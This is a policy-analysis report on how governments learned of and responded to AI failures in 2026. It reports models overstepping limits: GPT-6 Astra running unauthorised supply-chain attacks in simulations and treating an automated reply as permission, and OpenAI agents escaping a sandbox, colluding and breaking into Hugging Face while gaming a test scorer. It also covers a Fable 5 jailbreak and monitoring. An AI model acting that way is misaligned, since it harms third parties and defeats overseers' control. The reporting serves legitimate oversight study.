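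The institute then checked whether a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, would behave the same way, this time entirely in simulation. The institute gave Astra a cybersecurity task before the model's public release, again with the cyber classifiers off. Astra carried out a complete attack on simulated software projects outside the task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 never did so, though the institute gave it fewer tests.

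*GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that clearer instructions greatly reduced attacks. When the institute stated plainly that anything not listed was out of scope, complete attacks on the ten scenarios most likely to provoke one fell from 26 of 50 runs (52%) to 4 of 49 (about 8%). Astra also often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes took this as permission even after noting that no human had written the reply.

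The main limitation is that Astra may have recognised the simulation and behaved differently because of it. UK AISI still thought the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports. The institute also noted that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block this behaviour.

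OpenAI almost certainly knew about these results when it released Astra on 3 September. Socket, a software security company, reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the system card, the technical document published with the model, described independent tests with the same kind of simulated attack, but that the launch announcement left them out. UK AISI published its full report on 28 September, more than three weeks after the launch. There is no sign that the finding delayed the release. OpenAI may have judged that its safeguards were enough for the public version, in which case the finding gave the company reason to question them but did not change its plans.

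In the same system card, OpenAI seems to contradict the institute, saying that Astra is better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Both results could be true, since a model might behave better in everyday coding and worse when a hard security task gives it a reason to exceed its authorised scope. The choice of test therefore matters a great deal to an official deciding whether to worry, and without UK AISI the only published comparison might have been the company's.

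### Fixes are easier to get than delays

OpenAI needed perhaps a day of engineering work to fix what CAISI found in 2025, and the fix protected customers and the company's reputation. Delaying Astra would have been a far greater burden. This fits the earlier argument that a voluntary channel works better for failures that take little effort to fix. The evidence is only a handful of cases, however, and a company that quietly postponed a release after a government test might never disclose it.

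Companies also control what the institutes see, and tests before release would miss a model used only in-house, such as the one behind the Hugging Face intrusion. UK AISI has started to get more access inside companies, and by July 2026 it was testing the monitors that some of them use to watch their own AI agents. But companies can also narrow that access. OpenAI's review of outside testing covers requests for open internet access and reduced safeguards. There were good reasons to review both after July, but a test without them may reveal less about what a model would do.

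The American institute, CAISI, has an annual budget of $10 million, has no permanent director and has published none of its regular assessments since August, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, a rewritten news report. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could soften findings to suit the industry. An institute that stops publishing may still be briefing companies and ministers, but outsiders cannot check whether it is.

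CAISI is still active, and in October it joined the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA in publishing ten practices for incidents during training and testing. Under these, developers are asked to share both incidents and near misses with CAISI and the NSA, The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports. This covers more than the Californian or European definitions, but developers don't have to comply. CAISI cannot stop a model, but other parts of the American government can, and in June the government used an export order to take Claude Fable 5 offline.

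UK AISI responds to complaints about its lack of power by saying that its job is instead to help governments understand the risks of AI and help developers make their models more secure. It has also argued that state testers can bring national security expertise to the work. On this view, the 2025 fixes and the NCSC's warning are successes, and ministers and legislators should decide whether to block a release. This is a reasonable defence of the institute, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that informing a government can take the place of binding rules.

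The institute calls the July behaviour "precisely the kind" that it exists to uncover, although its staff found it through general security monitoring rather than anything built into the test. The institute wrote in its September report that knowing about earlier incidents had helped it look for the same failure in Astra, but that spotting kinds of failure no previous model had shown remained "an urgent and open technical question". Even a government with good testers therefore needs companies to tell it what has already gone wrong.

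## Grok's sexualised images and the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account

Early in 2026, governments learned of two serious failures from the public and the press, not from official testers or company reports. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was producing sexualised pictures of real people, including children. In British Columbia, a teenager who killed eight people had earlier described gun violence to ChatGPT, and OpenAI had banned the account without telling the police. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, a brief for two Canadian ministers, cites both cases as reasons to bring chatbots under binding law immediately.

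Several governments had the power to investigate Grok or block it. Canada had no AI statute that required OpenAI to report the shooter's account, so its ministers could only talk to the company and threaten to legislate. The Canadian case is therefore a better test of the strong claim that governments can get companies to change without binding rules.

### Grok, the regulators and the blocks

xAI had built Grok into Musk's social network, X. A user could reply to a woman's photograph with a request such as "put her in a bikini", and Grok would post the altered picture publicly. Cases surfaced in May 2025, and by late December such requests had become a craze. One analysis of 24 hours from 5 January estimated that Grok was making 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour. Regulators did not need a report from xAI, because anyone could see the images on X.

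| Date in 2026 | Governments | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 2 January | French ministers report Grok's images to prosecutors | Musk jokes about a picture of a toaster in a bikini |
| 5–6 January | Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, contacts X; its Irish counterpart consults the European Commission | |
| 9 January | Britain's prime minister raises the possibility of banning X; Japan's Cabinet Office requests improvements | Grok stops posting images on X for users who don't pay |
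| 10–11 January | Indonesia blocks Grok, then Malaysia does | |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | |
| 14 January | California's attorney general opens an investigation | xAI says X users can no longer use Grok to put real people in revealing clothing |
| 16–23 January | The Philippines blocks Grok on the 16th and restores it on the 21st; Malaysia restores it on the 23rd | xAI promises the Philippines that it will remove certain tools; X adds safeguards |
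| 26 January | The European Commission announces an investigation | |
| 1–3 February | Indonesia restores access; Paris prosecutors search X's offices | |
| By 19 March | | The image tool on Grok's own website and app becomes available only to subscribers |

The restriction of 9 January came four days after Ofcom contacted X and a week after the French referral, but before any country had blocked Grok. It was weak because people who didn't pay could still alter photographs with X's "Edit image" button or in Grok's own app. It was also a paywall, which brings in money.

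By 14 January, when xAI announced the stronger restriction, two countries had blocked Grok and Ofcom had opened its formal investigation. California's announcement came the same day. xAI may have been responding to any or all of these. After the change, verified X users and people using the separate app could still make sexualised images.

No government action clearly triggered the March change. The European investigations were already weeks old, three teenagers from Tennessee had sued xAI on 16 March, and xAI may simply have wanted more subscribers.

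The best evidence that market access mattered comes from the Philippines and Malaysia, which both cut Grok off and restored it only after xAI or X had promised or made changes. Japan is a rough comparison. Its officials summoned X's Japanese subsidiary on 9 January and handed over written questions, but Japan's AI law has no penalties, and the most the officials could threaten was non-binding advice. A week later the responsible minister said X had not replied. X did reply to Ofcom, which could open a formal investigation and soon did. This comparison covers only one company over a couple of weeks, and X may have thought its worldwide announcement on 14 January answered Japan too.

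Legal power is hard to separate from market access, because governments need a legal basis to block a service. The Philippines, for example, relied on its laws against child pornography and cybercrime. Apple and Google could also have cut Grok off from many phones by removing it from their app stores, as three US senators and a campaign group asked them to. Anything the two companies told xAI privately could have mattered as much as a regulator's letter.

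X held users responsible. It said it removed illegal content, suspended accounts and worked with governments, and that anyone who asked Grok for illegal material would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Musk accused the British government of looking for an excuse for censorship. On 14 January he said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had generated. But xAI decided which images Grok could generate, and it could have introduced the January restrictions months earlier.

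Information alone was not enough. The images had been public since May 2025, but the first restriction came only after regulators had contacted X and newspapers around the world had covered the story. Pressure did not solve the problem completely either. In June 2026 Wired reported that Grok was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, and Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok's image generation had broken Canadian privacy law. On 10 January Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had said the government was not considering a ban on X, which would have been its strongest threat.

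### What OpenAI knew about the shooter

Six weeks later Solomon was asking OpenAI why it had not called the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, gave its fullest answer in a letter to him dated 26 February. According to the letter, an automated system detected the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer the case because it saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence.

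*More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) quotes the company's standard as an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". A user could therefore describe shootings at length without meeting it, if nothing suggested that an attack was imminent.

British Columbia later sued OpenAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the province alleges that the company's reviewers thought the user posed a credible risk and recommended telling the authorities, but that its leaders declined because the case did not meet a higher threshold. No court has yet tested this allegation. If it is true, better detection would not have changed the decision, because OpenAI's staff had already recognised the danger.

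The shooter also had a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public.

On 10 February 2026 the 18-year-old shooter killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people. She then killed five students and an education assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI shared the chat logs with the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) only after the attack, about eight months after it had banned the first account. Tom's Hardware points out that OpenAI's privacy policy for Canada in June 2025 already allowed it to give personal data to the authorities to protect the public, but did not oblige it to.

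British Columbia's lawsuit says that one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the shooting, which is possible but far from certain. Police had already visited the family's home several times over the shooter's mental health, most recently in spring 2025, and had once seized guns there and later returned them to their lawful owner. US prosecutors, who have charged a man with helping her, say the two discussed preparations on the messaging service Discord from November 2025. So police who visited in June 2025 might not have found a plan, although a warning about gun violence could have made them more reluctant to leave guns in the house. The contents of the second account could change this assessment, but OpenAI has not published them.

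### What the ministers asked for and got

The public learned about the banned account from the Wall Street Journal. Solomon then called OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa, where he and three other ministers met them on 24 February. He said afterwards that Canadians expected AI companies to pass on credible warning signs of violence "in a timely and responsible way", according to Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026). CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI brought no substantial new safety measures but promised to return with concrete proposals. The justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation if the company did not change quickly, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*.

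O'Leary's letter followed two days after the meeting. She said that mental health and behavioural experts now helped to assess difficult cases, and that OpenAI had made its criteria for police referrals more flexible. The new criteria allowed for the possibility that a user might be about to commit violence without mentioning a target, a method or a time. Under them, she wrote, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. She also promised:

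- a direct point of contact for Canadian police
- better referrals to local helplines for users in distress
- stronger detection of banned users who open new accounts
- periodic reviews of the thresholds that the automated systems use to detect possible violence

On 27 February, Solomon said the letter lacked a detailed plan for carrying out these commitments, and he did not rule out changing the law (Global News, 2026). He also planned to question other AI companies, according to *Minister to grill more AI companies over safety protocols* (Osman, 2026).

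On 4 March Solomon spoke by video to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* notes that much of what Altman agreed to was already in the letter. The main addition was a review of old cases. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon wanted OpenAI to look again at every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether the RCMP should see it. OpenAI would also consider involving Canadian experts in high-risk cases, and would give the government a report on its new systems for identifying dangerous users. Solomon said he would ask the Canadian AI Safety Institute to examine that report. CTV News' *Minister says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* later reported that the institute was looking at the company's protocols.

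The ministers can take clear credit for the police contact point, since O'Leary wrote that OpenAI was setting it up at their request. That was also easy to agree to. The looser referral criteria mattered much more, but O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had started refining them "several months ago", before the ministers had heard about the account. If so, the meeting did not cause that change. Global News asked OpenAI exactly when the changes took effect, and OpenAI did not answer.

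The most interesting request is for a review of old cases. OpenAI says its looser criteria would have led it to refer the shooter's account. If it had adopted them before the shooting and reviewed accounts it had already flagged, it might have done so while the shooter was still preparing. Tumbler RidgeLines' *OpenAI makes changes to safeguard Canadians, says Solomon* quotes a statement in which Solomon says Altman confirmed that OpenAI was carrying out such a review. But when BetaKit asked, the company's spokesperson did not specifically confirm it.

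The talks therefore produced some changes in procedure and several promises within about a week. There is no sign that OpenAI moved money from other work or delayed a product. The ministers had also threatened a law while the shooting was in the news, so they were not relying on persuasion alone. When Altman and Solomon spoke, OpenAI still had not shown the government the main evidence, the shooter's conversations, so the ministers could not judge for themselves whether the June decision had been reasonable.

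### Whether companies should report their users

Michael Geist, a professor at the University of Ottawa, thinks mandatory reporting at a lower threshold could harm privacy. He told BetaKit that people would be reluctant to have Google monitor their emails and report on them, and that he saw no significant difference with a chatbot. The media commentator Amber Mac rejected the comparison, saying chatbots are designed to be agreeable and persuasive, which could be deadly in the wrong hands. That is a good reason to make chatbots safer, but it doesn't make a user's conversations less private.

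Another reason for caution is that automated filters could flag far more innocent users than attackers. OpenAI says hundreds of millions of people use its products, and very few of them are planning an attack. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a chatbot has 300 million users and 300 of them, or one in a million, are future attackers. A filter that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags one in 10,000 innocent users would report 270 attackers and about 30,000 innocent people. Human reviewers can remove many of the false alarms, but only by reading private conversations. The Tumbler Ridge account was an easier case because OpenAI had already read the messages and found them serious enough to ban the user.

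On 10 June the Government of Canada introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. It would require chatbot services to reduce the risk of harmful content and behaviour, and to be open about their thresholds for reporting users who intend to harm themselves or someone else. A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the law and issue guidelines on when services should notify the RCMP about content suggesting that someone will kill or seriously harm another person (Government of Canada, 2026, *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*).

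Neither of these government summaries describes an outright duty to call the police. The Parliament of Canada summarises the bill as requiring "measures to ensure intervention in crisis situations". *Safe Social Media Act Tabled in the House of Commons*, a note by the law firm BD&P, says this means directing users to crisis services. A company could presumably do that without telling anyone outside the company.

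Openness about thresholds is close to what Geist wanted instead of police reporting. But he had also opposed extending online harms law to chatbots in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (Geist, 2026). *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion piece in The Epoch Times, warns that the obligations are unclear while penalties could reach 3% of a company's gross global revenue. A company facing that risk might treat even non-binding guidelines as compulsory and report too many people.

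### British Columbia goes to court

The provincial government also began by talking to OpenAI. Its premier, David Eby, asked for an apology, and Solomon supported him (The Canadian Press, *Solomon tells OpenAI CEO Sam Altman that Tumbler Ridge deserves apology*, 2026). Altman later apologised for not alerting the police. Victims' families sued OpenAI on 29 April, and on 7 July the province announced that it had hired law firms in Canada and the United States (Hitchins, *Government to pursue legal options against OpenAI, retains counsel*, 2026). In early September, witnesses to the shooting filed 30 more lawsuits. Eby blamed these on OpenAI, which he said had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

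British Columbia and the local school district sued OpenAI and Altman in a federal court in San Francisco on 21 September. They accuse the defendants of negligence, of selling a defective product and of "aiding and abetting a mass shooting", according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI*. They want money, partly to pay for a new school, and a court order requiring safety changes to ChatGPT. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said California was where OpenAI had known about the conversations and failed to report them. OpenAI may argue that the case belongs in a more convenient court. Sharma has also asked Canada's federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies can be held accountable for crimes arising from their technology.

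The lawsuit could also give the province access to the shooter's conversations. Sharma said provincial officials had asked to see them and OpenAI had refused. The province now wants the court to make OpenAI produce them immediately.

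## The June 2026 order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

Canada's ministers could only threaten OpenAI with a future law, but the US government already had a law it could use against Anthropic. In June 2026, US officials heard of a way past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model. They asked Anthropic to withdraw the model, but it stayed online until they issued an order. Anthropic then switched it off within five hours.

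### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against such use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which organisations use its models to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

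Government bodies had tested Fable 5 beforehand. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had approved the launch, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's model card as reporting that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days.

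Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found another way past them and promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials, who encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so that day, adding that every developer's frontier models worried him, not only Anthropic's. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives this account, and its sources say that Jassy's call with the White House was about something else. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, a Politico article (Cai and Haslett, 2026), cites a person who says the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. Either way, the government learned of it through a conversation between a chief executive and a cabinet secretary, and no agency was responsible for receiving such news.

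The events below took place the next day. Times are Eastern and come from Anthropic, Cai and Haslett, and Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

| 12 June | Event |
|---|---|
| Morning | Bessent, the White House chief of staff and other senior officials discuss the model |
| About noon | Officials first ask to speak to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive |
| 1 pm | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to an Anthropic source |
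| Afternoon | Amodei joins three calls with officials and argues that the jailbreak is narrow |
| 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's order arrives |
| About 10 pm | Users lose access |

Officials say they spent hours trying to persuade the company, while Anthropic's side stresses the 90-minute deadline. Both accounts can be true, since the deadline passed at about 2:30 and the letter came almost three hours later.

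This case allows an unusually direct comparison between a request and an order, because the same officials gave Anthropic the same warning with both on the same day. The models went offline only once refusal carried a legal penalty. The request that afternoon failed, though a more patient and detailed one might have worked.

### What the government told Anthropic

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed the order. It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States. American export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export even if nothing leaves the country, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and it disabled both models for everyone.

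Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never before used the power he cited. Other specialists doubted that the power applied, because customers use the models remotely and the export regulations don't control remote access. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), a congressional letter to Lutnick, called the order a significant new use of export controls that raised questions for the whole American AI industry, but Anthropic complied with it.

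The letter gave little explanation. Reuters reported that it expressed a fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models. Bloomberg reporters who saw the letter wrote that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions (The Straits Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*). Both descriptions are consistent with a letter that named a general danger but no particular flaw. Amodei evidently knew which jailbreak officials had in mind, because he argued about it on the calls. But Anthropic said that evening that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order.

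### How serious the flaw was

Officials checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA) and felt they had "proof", Cai and Haslett report. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Amodei had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the administration had acted reluctantly. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" for the loss of trust. Some officials reportedly suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) adds that it was unclear what evidence they had, and that Anthropic says the White House never raised Chinese access in their talks.

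In Anthropic's view, the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. The most worrying result was code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later gave the same problem to at least eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, and says every one produced the same demonstration. If so, taking Fable 5 offline denied attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

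Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. But a government team with Amazon's report could have checked its claim by trying the same problem on other models, probably within a day or two. Anthropic also says that CAISI later tested Fable 5's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic on the technical question, although the NSA may have known things it could not publish.

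The order is easier to defend as a precaution, because the government could lift the shutdown later but had no quick way to rule out an irreversible attack on a bank or a power grid. The same precaution would be hard to repeat in future cases. Every current model can be jailbroken in some way, so a government that recalled models whenever somebody found a jailbreak would, as Anthropic argued, stop almost all new releases.

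Anthropic said officials should have the power to block a model under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It said this order met none of those conditions.

### Whether the Pentagon dispute shaped the response

Some people suspected the order was motivated by a dispute from earlier in the year. The Defense Department had wanted a contract allowing it to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. When they failed to agree, the administration told federal agencies to stop using the company's models, and in March the department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). Anthropic was the first American company to receive that label, and it went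 to court over it. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked in the administration, said he couldn't tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic in particular or extreme caution about national security. Sacks denied any link to the dispute.

The timing doesn't fit simple revenge very well. Relations had improved by April, when Anthropic coordinated the release of an earlier Mythos model with security agencies. The administration later approved a list of 111 organisations that would get access. If officials also approved the launch of Fable 5, they passed up an easier chance to hurt the company.

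A disagreement over foreign access better explains why the administration chose an export control. Anthropic told officials that it had added about 50 organisations to the approved list, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Anthropic's side says it cut that company off quickly when asked. According to Herrera and Nolan, the Washington Post reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's report gave some officials a reason to do what they already wanted to do. The Pentagon dispute probably also made them less inclined to believe Amodei when he told them the flaw was minor.

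### The executive order and GPT-5.6 Sol

The administration's worry also seems to have extended beyond one company. On 26 June OpenAI said it would temporarily limit its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to government-approved customers. The administration had asked for the limit, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic’s Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). An official had earlier said that any future model more capable than Mythos would have to go through the government before release.

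Formally, the government had no such requirement. President Trump signed the executive order on voluntary vetting on 2 June, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). The order is sometimes dated to May because Politico published a nearly identical draft on 22 May. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, while the final order allowed 30 and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a summary by the lobbying firm BGR.

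The Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text of Trump's order, states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. Ten days after Trump signed it, Lutnick required a licence under a different law. This didn't formally contradict Trump's order, because the order leaves agencies' existing powers alone. But Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) says Lutnick had effectively created a licensing regime. Trump's order also gave officials 60 days to design the vetting framework, and Jassy spoke to Bessent on the ninth day.

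OpenAI gave up revenue by agreeing to limit Sol's release, but it had good reason to think that an order could follow if it refused. Anthropic had turned down a request two weeks earlier and lost its two best models the same day. OpenAI's decision therefore may not show that a government can get a lot just by asking.

Both companies then pushed for Congress to put the voluntary vetting scheme into law, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Following two-week US government ban, Anthropic’s Fable 5 to come back online*. Both were planning to sell shares to the public, and investors would presumably prefer known rules to a phone call with a 90-minute deadline.

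### How the controls came off

Anthropic's engineers met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June, and the two sides talked almost daily. Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, came back first. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that on 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply it without a licence to a list of named organisations, including their foreign employees. The government could vet everyone on a short list, but it could not vet all of Fable 5's users. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July after almost three weeks offline. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

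In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. DW reported these terms from a letter seen by Reuters, in which Lutnick also kept the right to reimpose the controls.

Anthropic's one identifiable technical change was a new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts harmless coding work more often. Most of its other responses were promises. Anthropic said it would give officials earlier access to models and safeguards, tell them about significant jailbreaks, and set aside staff and "a significant compute allocation" for joint research and testing. Setting aside staff and compute would count as moving resources to safety, but Anthropic named no amount. It had already doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards by reassigning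 staff from other teams, but it did so in the month before the launch, so the order cannot have been the cause.

Lutnick publicly explained the reversal by saying the government had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable 5 had "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reports. Another developer could not prepare for that test. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and said it undercut global safety.

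### A standard for judging the next report

The government and Anthropic agreed that somebody had found a jailbreak, but they disagreed about how much it mattered and had no shared way to settle the question. In 2025, by contrast, CAISI had worked out what an attacker could do with the flaws in ChatGPT Agent before it reported them, and OpenAI fixed them without any minister getting involved. Officials who learn of a flaw and can't measure how serious it is have to choose between trusting the company and assuming the worst. In June 2026 they assumed the worst, and the tool available to them could only turn off access for an enormous number of people at once.

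By 18 June, according to a Politico report that Herrera and Nolan cite, the two sides were planning a joint framework for deciding when a jailbreak was a serious danger. In July Anthropic published an early draft of its own, on which it had been working with Glasswing partners. It rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4 by adding up scores for four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
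- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily an attacker could find it

If the first score is zero, the rating is zero whatever the others are. Amazon's finding would rate zero if Anthropic is right that other available models could do the same things. The rule is sensible, but it makes the rating depend on that disputed claim, and under the draft a developer could score its own model. CNAS proposed similar criteria in June but wanted CAISI and the NSA to receive each report, reproduce the jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and then match the response to the risk.

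Anthropic's page still described its scale as an early draft on 22 November. The White House's vetting framework may contain a standard of this kind, but it is unpublished, so outsiders can't check. Anthropic had opened a programme for reporting Fable 5 jailbreaks, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in August, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, that researchers still lacked a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks to AI companies.

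The order may also have made future reports less likely. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Anthropic lost Fable 5 for almost three weeks over a flaw that another company had reported and that Anthropic considered trivial. A developer that finds a similar flaw in its own model now has reason to fear that telling a cabinet secretary could take the model offline.

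## The Hugging Face intrusion and Washington's response

Almost three weeks after the US government lifted its controls on Fable 5, OpenAI discovered that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. It seems to have told officials quickly, but by then Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement, and some OpenAI staff had seen agents getting onto the internet around the end of May.

### What the agents did

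The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests to measure the models' full ability. It kept the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, the company's internal package store. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory to get online. They guessed that Hugging Face might host material related to the test, and found login credentials that some of its users had left exposed on the public web. They used these credentials and some flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run code on 41 of the production "workers" that process its datasets, and to download four private code repositories.

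Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined the attack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). Those figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to work at OpenAI for six days.

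OpenAI first said that the models wanted the test's solutions, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to understand how the scoring system worked. Redwood researcher Greenblatt reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents developed a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it.

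### Who knew, and when

Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face and in government |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory; around this time an internal team notices the message board and forbidden internet access | |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the run need not stop | |
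| 5–7 July | Staff find that agents have taken over Artifactory, rebuild it and resume the cyber tests | |
| 8 July | Agents get back onto the internet | |
| 11–13 July | | Agents compromise Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion and says it has told law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | |
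| 19 July | A new alert leads staff to agents attacking OpenAI's own network | |
| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible | OpenAI tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces it publicly | |
| 23 July | | A White House official says the president's technology adviser has had a briefing |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | |

Hugging Face caught the intrusion with its own AI-assisted monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company then used AI to review more than 17,000 recorded events. It tried commercial models first, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Hugging Face worked out that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not whose model it was. Law enforcement therefore heard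 about an AI-driven break-in several days before anyone connected it with OpenAI.

OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion almost by accident. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and they contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials replaced. Hugging Face had already replaced two because it knew an attacker had taken them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). It had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own investigation. Hugging Face or the FBI might well have traced the attack to OpenAI before long, so OpenAI had little to gain by keeping quiet.

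The published dates for the intrusion differ, mostly because they refer to different things. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports a later analysis by Hugging Face that puts the hacking between 9 and 13 July. The longer period probably includes preparation, since on the 9th the agents took over an application on another cloud service from which they later launched the attack. METR examined 7–13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope. Press accounts also disagree about whether the attack took hours or days. The agents needed less than 13 hours to get from one worker to administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's clusters, but they continued the attack for days.

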